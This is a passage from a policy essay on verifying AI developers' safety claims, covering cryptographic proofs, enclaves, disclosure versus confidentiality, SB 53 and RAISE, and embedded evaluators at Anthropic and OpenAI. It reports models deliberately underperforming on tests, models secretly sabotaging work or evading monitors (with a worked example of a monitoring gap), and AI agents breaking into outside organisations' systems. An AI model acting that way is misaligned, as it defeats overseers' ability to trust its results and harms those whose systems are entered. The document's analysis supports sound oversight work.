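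6. A customer can later send an encrypted prompt to an enclave that runs the same model. This enclave first compares the model's hash with the one in the log, and stops if they differ. Otherwise it returns the answer with an attestation that links it to the test result.

Anyone can rebuild the enclave's published software and confirm that its hash matches the one in the attestation. The public can therefore check, without seeing the questions, that the test took place as described. The last step also addresses the possibility that the tested model differs from the one that answers customers.

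Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no graphics processors. They had to use a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and compress it to fit. They ran 500 prompts on each of three benchmarks and compared the enclave with ordinary machines:

| Machine | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on general-knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
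| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| Graphics processor, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the graphics processor. The paper's lower figure, 21.7 times, compares an ordinary processor without an enclave to the graphics processor. Most of the extra cost came from not using a graphics processor, since the enclave itself only about doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors that support enclaves could reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

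At the enclave prototype's speed, 1,024,000 tokens would take about 155 hours and cost $59, compared with 2.6 hours for FlashProve, which used a much larger model. With suitable graphics processors, the enclave would probably be faster, because it runs the model normally and only has to sign the result, while FlashProve has to prove the calculation. An enclave can also run long tasks with tools and choose words at random, which FlashProve cannot do.

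But an enclave's attestation is a statement signed by a piece of hardware, and it is only as trustworthy as that hardware. Schnabl and colleagues cite several known ways to attack enclaves, including *side channels*, clues such as timing that leak from a sealed computation. They suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. However, this puts the secrets in more places, and one broken enclave would be enough to leak the weights or the questions.

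Some systems that use attestations don't let outsiders check them. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes how Google's Private AI Compute gives a server its credentials only after comparing the server's attestation with "internal reference values". This may protect users well, but people outside Google cannot make the same comparison without knowing those values.

### What a proven score establishes

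Suppose a developer commits to a model, has it answer 1,000 published questions about working with dangerous viruses, and publishes valid proofs of all its answers. The model gets 31% right, and the developer concludes that it lacks expert knowledge of the subject. Anyone can mark the answers, so there is no reason left to doubt the score.

The conclusion still depends on whether the questions measure dangerous knowledge and whether the model answered as well as it could. A model that deliberately gives wrong answers can get a low score, and the proof of that score will still be valid. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call making tests robust against models trained to underperform "a very difficult open problem". They think special hardware could plausibly verify that no such training took place, but that doing this without exposing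 private information would also be very hard.

The proofs also don't show how many other tests the developer ran. FlashProve's greedy decoding helps a little, because the same model gives the same answers every time, so the developer cannot rerun the test to get a better score. But the developer could still try 27 versions of the model, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, or many wordings of the questions, and prove only the best result.

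If the developer publishes a single commitment to a model before an outsider writes the questions, it can no longer pick a model to suit them. The outsider can also insist on seeing every answer, including the bad ones. These safeguards cover only the tests that the outsider sets. The developer may have run a hundred others in private, and to show that it had not, it would have to account for everything its computers had done.

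A proof about one model also does not rule out that others exist. Anthropic's August risk rating covered a model it had not released, and no number of proofs about its public models would have revealed that model's existence.

Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would monitor what goes in and out and sign statements about it. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys. States could then show one another that they had not used a particular set of chips to train any model with more than an agreed amount of computing power. But a state could train such a model on chips outside that set, so inspectors would also have to find out which chips exist.

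Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is similarly meant for an arms-control agreement between rival states, but Cankaya wants a system that could be added to existing data centres. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya invites readers to point out its flaws.

Governments increasingly decide which models need closer attention by the total computing power used to train them, but here too they have to rely on what developers report, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang explain in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. FlashProve can't verify these reports, because it proves how a finished model produced an answer, not how the model was trained.

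Proofs are most useful for showing which model answered. If Anthropic had published commitments to Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and provided a proof of each answer, researchers could have told which biology questions its filters had passed to the older model. The proofs would not have covered the filters themselves. To check the proofs, researchers would also have needed any hidden instructions the company added to the prompt, because those are part of the model's input.

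### Who still has to be trusted

Enclaves require the public to trust the companies that make the hardware, such as Intel, AMD, Amazon and Nvidia. If a manufacturer lost control of its signing keys, or a government forced it to misuse them, someone could certify a test that never took place. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, Amazon both supplied the enclave and rented out the machine, so it would have been well placed to cheat.

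Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem, since readers can check them on any computer. But readers must rely on cryptographers' judgment, because a proof system is sound only if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, and nobody has proved that they are. Such beliefs can be wrong, and AI may help to expose the errors, as Mythos Preview did with the signature scheme HAWK. FlashProve is only weeks old and has had little scrutiny, though HAWK's weakness is not evidence that FlashProve has one.

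Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that Anthropic wrote FlashProve's main security guarantees as machine-checked proofs in Lean because Claude had helped to build the software. Anthropic supplies two verifiers. The slower one is written in Lean, with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only the statements covered by the soundness theorem. The one for everyday use is written in C++ and has no such guarantee, although the two agreed on every proof that Anthropic tried. Anyone who doubts the faster verifier can use the slower one.

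Anthropic also warns that the technical paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the code that runs may not match. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code, and Anthropic provides an interactive tool to help. Few people have the skills to do this, but anyone who has them can do it without permission, so it still counts as public verification.

The program that makes the proofs has no formal guarantee, which is mostly a problem for the company that runs it. A mistake in the program should not let a false proof past a correct verifier, but it might leak the weights. Anthropic notes that the time FlashProve takes to make a proof could reveal something about the weights. Companies with valuable weights have reason to wait until someone has fixed this.

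Readers also need to know what the commitment refers to. If a company publishes a hash and calls it "Claude", a valid proof shows only that the answer came from the model with that hash. Ticong points out that customers should get the hash from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity, because a hash from the service they are checking is not independent evidence of which model it is.

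An outside evaluator could be that party, testing the model with the developer's permission, confirming the hash of the version it tested, and publishing the hash in its report. Customers would still have to trust the evaluator's findings, but they could check for themselves whether those findings apply to the model they are using. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that participants gave this use considerable attention. It seemed feasible with current methods, and developers have their own reasons to want it, since the same proofs would help them notice if an intruder or employee had tampered with a model.

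## Deciding what to publish and what to keep confidential

Cryptography lets a developer prove a few facts about a hidden file, such as which model gave an answer. It helps much less with other evidence about safety, such as transcripts, interviews with staff, records of incidents and descriptions of security measures. At present the developer usually decides who may read each of these, and it has good reasons to withhold some and a financial interest in withholding more.

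### Reasons to keep evidence confidential

Some evidence is dangerous to publish. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help someone grow a deadly virus. A complete record would contain the questions, the model's best answers and the graders' notes on which answers would work in a laboratory, and someone could use it as a manual for growing the virus. Details of a company's security are risky too, because knowing where the company keeps the model's weights and which alarms failed in the last drill would help a thief steal them.

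Publishing a test can also spoil it, since developers can train on the questions. A company that explains exactly how it monitors its models shows attackers what to avoid, and later models may be trained on the explanation.

Trade secrets are harder to judge. A developer that fully explains how it trained a model to behave well may also reveal how it made the model so capable, which would save its rivals time and money. Outsiders might not mind rivals benefiting, but some worry about how fast AI is advancing. Anthropic gave the risk of speeding others up as one reason for its cuts to METR's analysis in November. Readers cannot easily assess this argument because they would have to see the missing details to know how much a rival would gain.

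A developer may withhold details about growing a virus to protect everyone, details about a training method mostly to protect the company and its investors, or a result because it is embarrassing. Someone who sees only a blacked-out paragraph can't tell which of these reasons applies.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot give people confidence that matches how safe AI systems are, because many details are legitimately confidential and others mean little to untrained readers. They therefore want auditors to examine such material. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, and the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would get the full version. They note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories. Several of the paper's many authors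 work for organisations that test or audit AI systems, so they have a professional interest in the proposal.

### What public scrutiny does to experts

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a different reason for caution in *Transparency is Surveillance*. He starts from the 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, in which the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that transparency can make people less honest. For example, head teachers who know that everything they write will become public may write bland, uninformative reports. On O'Neill's account, experts go on acting as before but invent different reasons to give the public.

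Nguyen thinks the damage can go further, because experts may start to do only what they can justify to people who lack their training. He calls this effect "epistemic intrusion". His example is Charity Navigator, a website that helps donors choose charities. For much of its existence, it rated charities mainly by the share of donations they spent on running costs. Donors could easily understand this measure and it looked sensible, but charities competed for better scores by cutting staff and administration, in many cases until they could no longer do their work well. In a shorter version of the argument, Nguyen calls it a paradox that people need experts because experts understand things that others don't, yet expect them to give reasons that everyone can follow.

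Something similar could happen in AI safety. A researcher who has read hundreds of transcripts may suspect that a model is hiding something but be unable to quantify the suspicion. If the company has to defend every decision in public, its managers may find it easier to release the model because it refused 99% of harmful requests than to delay it because one researcher is uneasy.

Nguyen's argument is strongest against simple scores for the general public. He distinguishes this *public-aimed transparency* from *expert-aimed transparency*, such as an epidemiologist sharing a dataset with other epidemiologists. He expects expert-aimed transparency to do less harm, though still some. Publishing transcripts and methods for outside scientists to study is closer to expert-aimed transparency, even if anyone can download the files.

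He also accepts that transparency exposes bias and corruption, and that people sometimes need a lot of it. He thinks it is most justified when the people being watched are likely to be biased and the people watching are careful and well-intentioned. AI developers clearly meet the first condition, because they judge the safety of products they are about to sell. Whether the second condition is met depends on who reads their reports.

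### Reasons to publish

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues the opposite in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra asks outside investigators to practise *evidence transparency*, which means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could read the report and form their own view on difficult scientific questions instead of relying on the investigators' judgement.

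Cotra considers this urgent because researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Two competent evaluators could interpret the same transcripts differently. If each published only a verdict, readers couldn't judge which verdict was better supported.

Cotra expects AI companies to be among the main beneficiaries. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to exchange detailed information in private, so their researchers read one another's published papers, system cards and risk reports. She says these rarely contain enough practical detail to be as helpful as they could be. To agree on common safety standards, each company has to know the others' practices in enough detail to try them on its own models.

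Scientists outside the industry could also help set those standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they stand to gain much less than company employees from moving fast. Cotra thinks standards written with their help would balance safety and speed very differently. Her point also weakens the argument that evidence needs expert readers, since many of those experts work at universities and will see only what companies publish.

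Publication would also let people check the evaluators' work. If an evaluator visits a company and publishes only a sentence of approval, nobody else can tell whether the evaluation was thorough. Requiring evaluators to publish their evidence and methods would let other scientists find mistakes and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly reviewer.

The first of these benefits conflicts with trade secrecy, because a description detailed enough for a rival to copy a safety method may also help it copy other things. Cotra concedes investigators must accept some redactions to protect intellectual property, and that they lack the time to publish everything. She cites METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. METR published an appendix on its methods but did not publish its prompts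 or code. Cotra still believes a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can.

### The German voting machines

In a case about voting machines, German judges considered whether official testing can replace checks by ordinary people. In the 2005 federal election, about two million people in five states voted on machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored votes only electronically. Germany's national metrology institute had tested sample machines, and the interior ministry had approved them. The ministry refused to release the test reports or Nedap's documents, saying they contained company secrets.

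The German Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled that the use of these electronic voting machines had been unconstitutional, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and without special expert knowledge. The court held that official testing could not replace this check. The judges thought that publishing the test reports or the source code would not help much either, because only interested specialists could evaluate them.

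That standard is much stricter than Cotra's, since it rules out relying on outside experts as well as official ones. In *Beyond Transparency*, Zeynep Pamuk has a similar worry about algorithms that governments use to make decisions. She argues that transparency promises to empower people but creates problematic relationships of dependence.

The judges had practical reasons for being so strict. Rigging an election with paper ballots takes considerable effort and carries a very high risk of discovery, while one change to voting machine software could alter the votes on many machines at once. But the court did not forbid voting machines altogether. A machine could print each vote on paper for the voter to check, and officials or interested citizens could count the papers later.

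Parts of this story resemble the situation in AI. A specialist body tested a complicated product, the results were kept from the public to protect a company's secrets, and one fault could have affected everyone who used it. The court also held that the authorities' duty to run an election properly was not enough to justify trust, because voters had to be able to satisfy themselves that it was run properly. People affected by an AI system could reasonably ask to be able to check claims about it themselves.

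AI has no equivalent of the paper ballot. Voters can check a printed ballot because they know how they voted, and anyone who can count can do a recount. No check that simple can show that a model will never help someone make a weapon. Publishing a test of whether a model would help might also cause harm, whereas counting ballots in public harms nobody as long as no one can link a ballot to a voter.

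The ruling also rests on the special role of elections, in which citizens hand power to their representatives. A company that publishes a safety claim does not exercise such power. The comparison is closer when a government decides in secret which models may go on sale, because the court based its ruling partly on a wider principle that citizens should be able to see how the state uses its power.

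The court's treatment of exceptions is more useful for AI than its standard. It accepted that lawmakers may limit public checks to serve another constitutional interest, as with postal voting, which allows more people to take part. It then asked whether any such interest justified the Nedap machines. Their supporters said that the machines prevented counting errors and spoiled ballots. The judges answered that a machine with a paper record could also prevent counting errors. They rejected speed as a justification too, since the constitution does not require a result shortly after the polls close. By this reasoning, a restriction needs a specific justification, and it fails if a less secretive arrangement would achieve the same aim.

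### What the two sides agree on

Brundage and colleagues disagree with Cotra less than their slogans suggest. *Frontier AI Auditing* has three METR employees among its authors. Both works call for people outside the company to examine material that the public can't see. Under both proposals, developers could keep some information confidential but could not judge their own work unsupervised.

Brundage and colleagues emphasise giving the public a trustworthy conclusion with a stated level of assurance, while Cotra emphasises giving it the evidence. Which is better probably depends on how far experts agree on how to check the claim. Financial auditors can issue a short opinion because accountants have agreed over many decades on how to examine a company's books. An AI auditor could issue a similar opinion on whether a company encrypts its stored weights, and most readers would need nothing more.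 Experts have not reached comparable agreement on how to tell whether a model has hidden objectives, so a verdict on that question is much less useful without the evidence.

### Deciding one piece of evidence at a time

A developer or evaluator can avoid treating a whole report as either public or secret by taking each table, transcript and description separately:

1. Ask who could misuse it, and what they could do with it that they cannot do already. If there is no convincing answer, publish it.
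2. Look for a safer form. A summary might be enough, or the material might become harmless after a few months. A commitment can fix its contents now, and a cryptographic proof can sometimes establish the relevant fact.
3. Work out who would lose the ability to check which claim. If outside scientists could no longer check the main conclusion, the reason for secrecy has to be much stronger.
4. If it has to stay secret, mark the gap, give the reason and set a date for reconsidering it.
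5. Reread what is left. Twenty reasonable cuts can together remove the support for a conclusion, and the author should then weaken the conclusion or restore some of the evidence.

The answers vary a good deal from one kind of evidence to another:

| Evidence | Who might misuse it | What to publish instead | What the public still could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about making a pathogen | Would-be weapon makers, and developers that train on them | Number, subjects and authors of the questions, plus a commitment | Whether the questions are any good |
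| An unpatched software flaw | Attackers | A commitment now, and the file after the patch | Whether the flaw is real, until then |
| Transcripts of a model misbehaving | Usually few people, though they may contain customers' data | Transcripts without names or working attack code | Whether they are typical |
| An estimate of how much AI speeds up research | Rivals | A range now, and the underlying data a year later | How the evaluator reached the estimate, until then |
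| Model weights | Thieves, rivals and anyone who wants to remove the safeguards | A commitment, and proofs of particular answers | How the developer trained the model |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer says its monitoring catches 92% of a model's attempts to sabotage its own work. Staff staged 500 attempts, 50 in each of ten categories, and the monitoring caught 460. These figures don't help anyone evade the monitoring, so the developer can publish them. The monitoring rules would help an attacker, so the developer could keep them confidential but let an outside evaluator read them and publish a statement on whether they match the developer's description.

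The 40 missed attempts are the hardest to decide on, because both readers and attackers would learn the most from them. If 38 of the misses were in one category, the monitoring would have caught only 24% of the attempts in that category and 99.6% of all the others. The overall figure of 92% would be badly misleading, since a model that used this one method would usually succeed. The developer could publish the results for all ten categories straight away, without naming the weak one, and add the name and the transcripts once it had fixed the problem. This would tell readers that the monitoring had a serious gap without showing attackers where it was.

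The developer should not be the only one to answer the questions in this procedure, because a bad result would embarrass it. Under current American state laws, however, the developer decides for itself what to redact.

### What California makes public

California enacted *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The publication rules do not cover models below that computing threshold, however capable they are. SB 53 requires a state department to review the definitions each year and consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify which models qualify.

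A company that meets these conditions must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The framework must explain, among other things, the company's danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. With each new model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved.

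Summaries are enough to comply with California's SB 53, so a company need not publish the error margins, human baselines or elicitation details that the STREAM standard recommends. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), notes that the bill does not prescribe standards for these disclosures.

The company may redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. This is better than cutting text without notice, because readers learn that something is missing and investigators may be able to see it later. But the rule does not require an official to approve the cuts in advance,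 or the company to publish the missing text after five years, even if the secret has lost its value.

Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. California exempts these documents from its public records law, so journalists cannot obtain them with a request. From January 2027, the office must report yearly on the incidents to the legislature and the governor, using only anonymised and aggregated information.

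The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, loss of control or tampering with weights that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. Claude's four break-ins at outside organisations, as Anthropic has described them, do not seem to fit any of these categories. The public knows about them because Anthropic chose to announce them.

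According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's authors responded to opposition by removing assessments of internal use from the public disclosure requirements. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large.

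SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This gives readers some reason to believe what companies publish, but the ban can be enforced only if someone discovers the falsehood. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will therefore depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the attorney general.

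Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They describe SB 53 as an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Two of the writers have since moved, one to Anthropic and the other to the office that receives the confidential reports. The report's description fits the law's aims better than its contents. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and must review incident reports, but SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections or tests. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California will have to strengthen its capacity to evaluate.

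### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, with the same computing-power threshold and an almost identical redaction rule. It goes a little further in places. A company's published framework must describe its practices "in detail", and the company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. It needs the state's agreement to send its summaries about internal use less often than every three months. New York also exempts these summaries and incident reports from disclosure, and its yearly report will not begin until 2028.

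Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Wiley adds that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules, which leaves room for stronger requirements later. Illinois has also passed a law on transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

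Congress could override all three. In June 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed a draft bill that would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It is mainly a system for informing officials and business customers. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories document their models, partly so that other companies can build products on them and meet their own legal duties. The European Commission explains that a separate chapter on safety and security applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. According to Baker Botts' *EU Releases General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these companies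 report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and keep detailed documentation for oversight. The code asks them to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks.

| | Open to the public | For officials only |
|---|---|---|
| California | Safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments for new models | Summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports within 15 days |
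| New York, from 2027 | Much the same, with a more detailed framework | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary to address serious risks | Incident reports and detailed documentation |

In both states, the public learns more about the models a company sells than about those it uses internally. Yet Anthropic's August risk rating and METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research both concerned unreleased models. The law would have let Anthropic give officials a summary of any such assessment without telling the public anything.

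### Government testing behind closed doors

An American executive order of June 2026 also called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give federal officials access to their top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In early November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not release information about the framework. Without that information, the public cannot know what test score would worry officials, or whether they would object to the release of a model that had done badly.

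Secret government tests can still be useful. Officials may know things about weapons and foreign hackers that they could never share with a company or a university, and they do not profit from selling the model. But someone who hears only that a model was tested learns very little about the model. Secret testing is also the part of AI oversight most like the German case, in which a ministry relied on test reports that it would not let voters read.

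Jake Taylor helped set up the federal AI safety effort at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) welcomes the government's use of a classified test of hacking ability to define which models need special attention. As a partial remedy, he wants NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to add public evaluations alongside the classified process, starting with biodefence, child safety and ways of tracing AI-generated material. The results would show what a system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured. Engineers working alongside the companies' own teams would build the tests. Taylor says the government lacked the money and access to arrange this in 2023.

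Taylor contrasts this with a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body funded by the leading AI companies. The body would test models that the companies volunteered up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this would put the measurement inside the institutions being measured. He has an interest in the matter too, since he now runs Axiomatic AI, a company that develops AI systems with trustworthy outputs.

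One objection to publishing a test is that it shows people what to evade. Taylor replies that cryptographers settled this question decades ago, because the algorithms that protect federal systems are public and people trust them partly for that reason. The comparison is only partly right, because a good encryption algorithm stays secure after publication as a result of its users keeping their keys secret, whereas a test of an AI model has no equivalent secret unless the testers withhold the questions.

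CAISI could avoid much of this problem by publishing its methods, the number of trials, the results, a few sample questions, and a commitment to the rest. Biodefence, one of Taylor's suggested starting points, would be among the hardest areas because the questions themselves may be dangerous. Tests of whether people can trace AI-generated images would be easier to publish in full.

Companies would also need a reason to take part. Taylor suggests that federal agencies could require companies that sell them AI systems to supply results from the public tests, including what the testers checked, how they checked it and how uncertain the results are. NIST has run a similar scheme for cryptographic products since 1995, and Taylor credits it with creating a market for trustworthy ones.

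## Arranging a check by specialists

When evidence has to stay confidential, a developer can let a few outsiders examine it and report what they find. The value of their report depends on terms the two sides settle beforehand: what the outsiders will examine, what they may see, who chooses and pays them, how long they have, and who decides what they publish.

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how, starting with GPT-4, the company gave outside teams early versions of its models and let them use their own methods. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised *embedded* evaluators, who would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced such an arrangement with METR. A month later,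 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

According to the two companies, and to accounts by Reuters and by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the main terms are:

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | A separate, agreed task for each assessor |
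| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, code, data and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; other limits vary by assessor |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Restricted; Apollo may speak only to staff OpenAI has approved |
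| Publication | No veto for Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Disputed cuts | METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

### What the evaluators examine

OpenAI has asked Apollo to assess four claims about subversion, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not encourage it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will judge how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Goodfire will study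 what goes on inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

A narrow scope lets an evaluator go into depth, but it limits what readers can conclude from a good result. If METR finds nothing alarming in the largest training run, readers will have learned little about OpenAI's other runs. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

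Mowshowitz points out that none of the four tasks covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a strange omission, because an on-site evaluator could access the records and staff that outsiders would need to check such claims.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded assessments cover at least how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's four tasks are mostly about alignment and monitoring. None seems to focus on permissions, even though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

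### What they may see

The European Union's Code of Practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define "appropriate", so for now each developer has to negotiate access with its evaluators.

The most important information Anthropic excludes from the evaluators' access is model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. When the stakes justify it, though, the company will generally try to share architectural details after internal approval. The six METR employees work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

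According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can send prompts to versions of an OpenAI model saved partway through training, and can read the model's reasoning from training and the rewards it received. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because it looks bad. Apollo will have trouble checking whether OpenAI keeps that promise, because it would have to see the missing data to know why OpenAI withheld it.

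Critics have objected most to the limits on talking to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees may know things that a company's documents don't record, such as which alerts people ignore or which test they quietly dropped. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots".

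Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can look for logs that show the gap. If it finds none, it can ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how this limits the conclusions, but not that the monitoring was off.

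Employees also have reason to be careful. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. All three had been closely involved with METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in and consider the new terms a retreat from the September promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list.

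### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. An audit gets a higher level when the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's claims.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with some non-public information | Much of what the company says | What that system is like, if the company's information is right |
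| AAL-2 | More non-public information, including how the company manages risk | Less of what the company says | How well the company handles risk as a whole |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions | Much the same, with considerably more confidence |
| AAL-4 | Enough to expose a company that is trying to deceive | Nothing a company could fake that would change the result | That no deception of any importance took place |

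Suppose a developer says that its monitoring catches 92% of its models' attempts at sabotage. An AAL-1 auditor might test the monitor and read the company's description of how staff use it. An AAL-2 auditor could also interview those staff and check records of past alerts to see whether anyone acted on them. An AAL-3 auditor would try to establish independently that the monitor covers every place where the company runs its models. An AAL-4 auditor would have to rule out that the company was hiding a second, unmonitored system.

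Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI in general. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. METR's new access at Anthropic seems to go some way towards AAL-2, because it covers the company's practices and includes conversations with its staff. OpenAI's pilots look closer to AAL-1.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, partly because an auditor would have to show that the company's records are complete as well as genuine. Neither commitments nor FlashProve's proofs can do this. To rule out a hidden project, auditors would need to account for all of the company's chips, including any it rents from others.

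An auditor who took nothing on trust would need many more people than evaluators now have, and the company would have to give them access to its most valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site, or having an AI system summarise material that the company can't share directly. They also want companies and philanthropists to fund research and early pilots of the two highest levels.

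### Who chooses and pays them

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluation team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or refuse its examiners.

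METR takes no money from AI companies and is funded by donations and grants from public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR discloses on its website that the companies have given it free access to models and tokens. It also depends on their cooperation, because a company that dislikes METR's findings can stop giving it access. METR acknowledged in its report on the four-company exercise of early 2026 that its need for good working relationships had affected the design of the process and some judgement calls.

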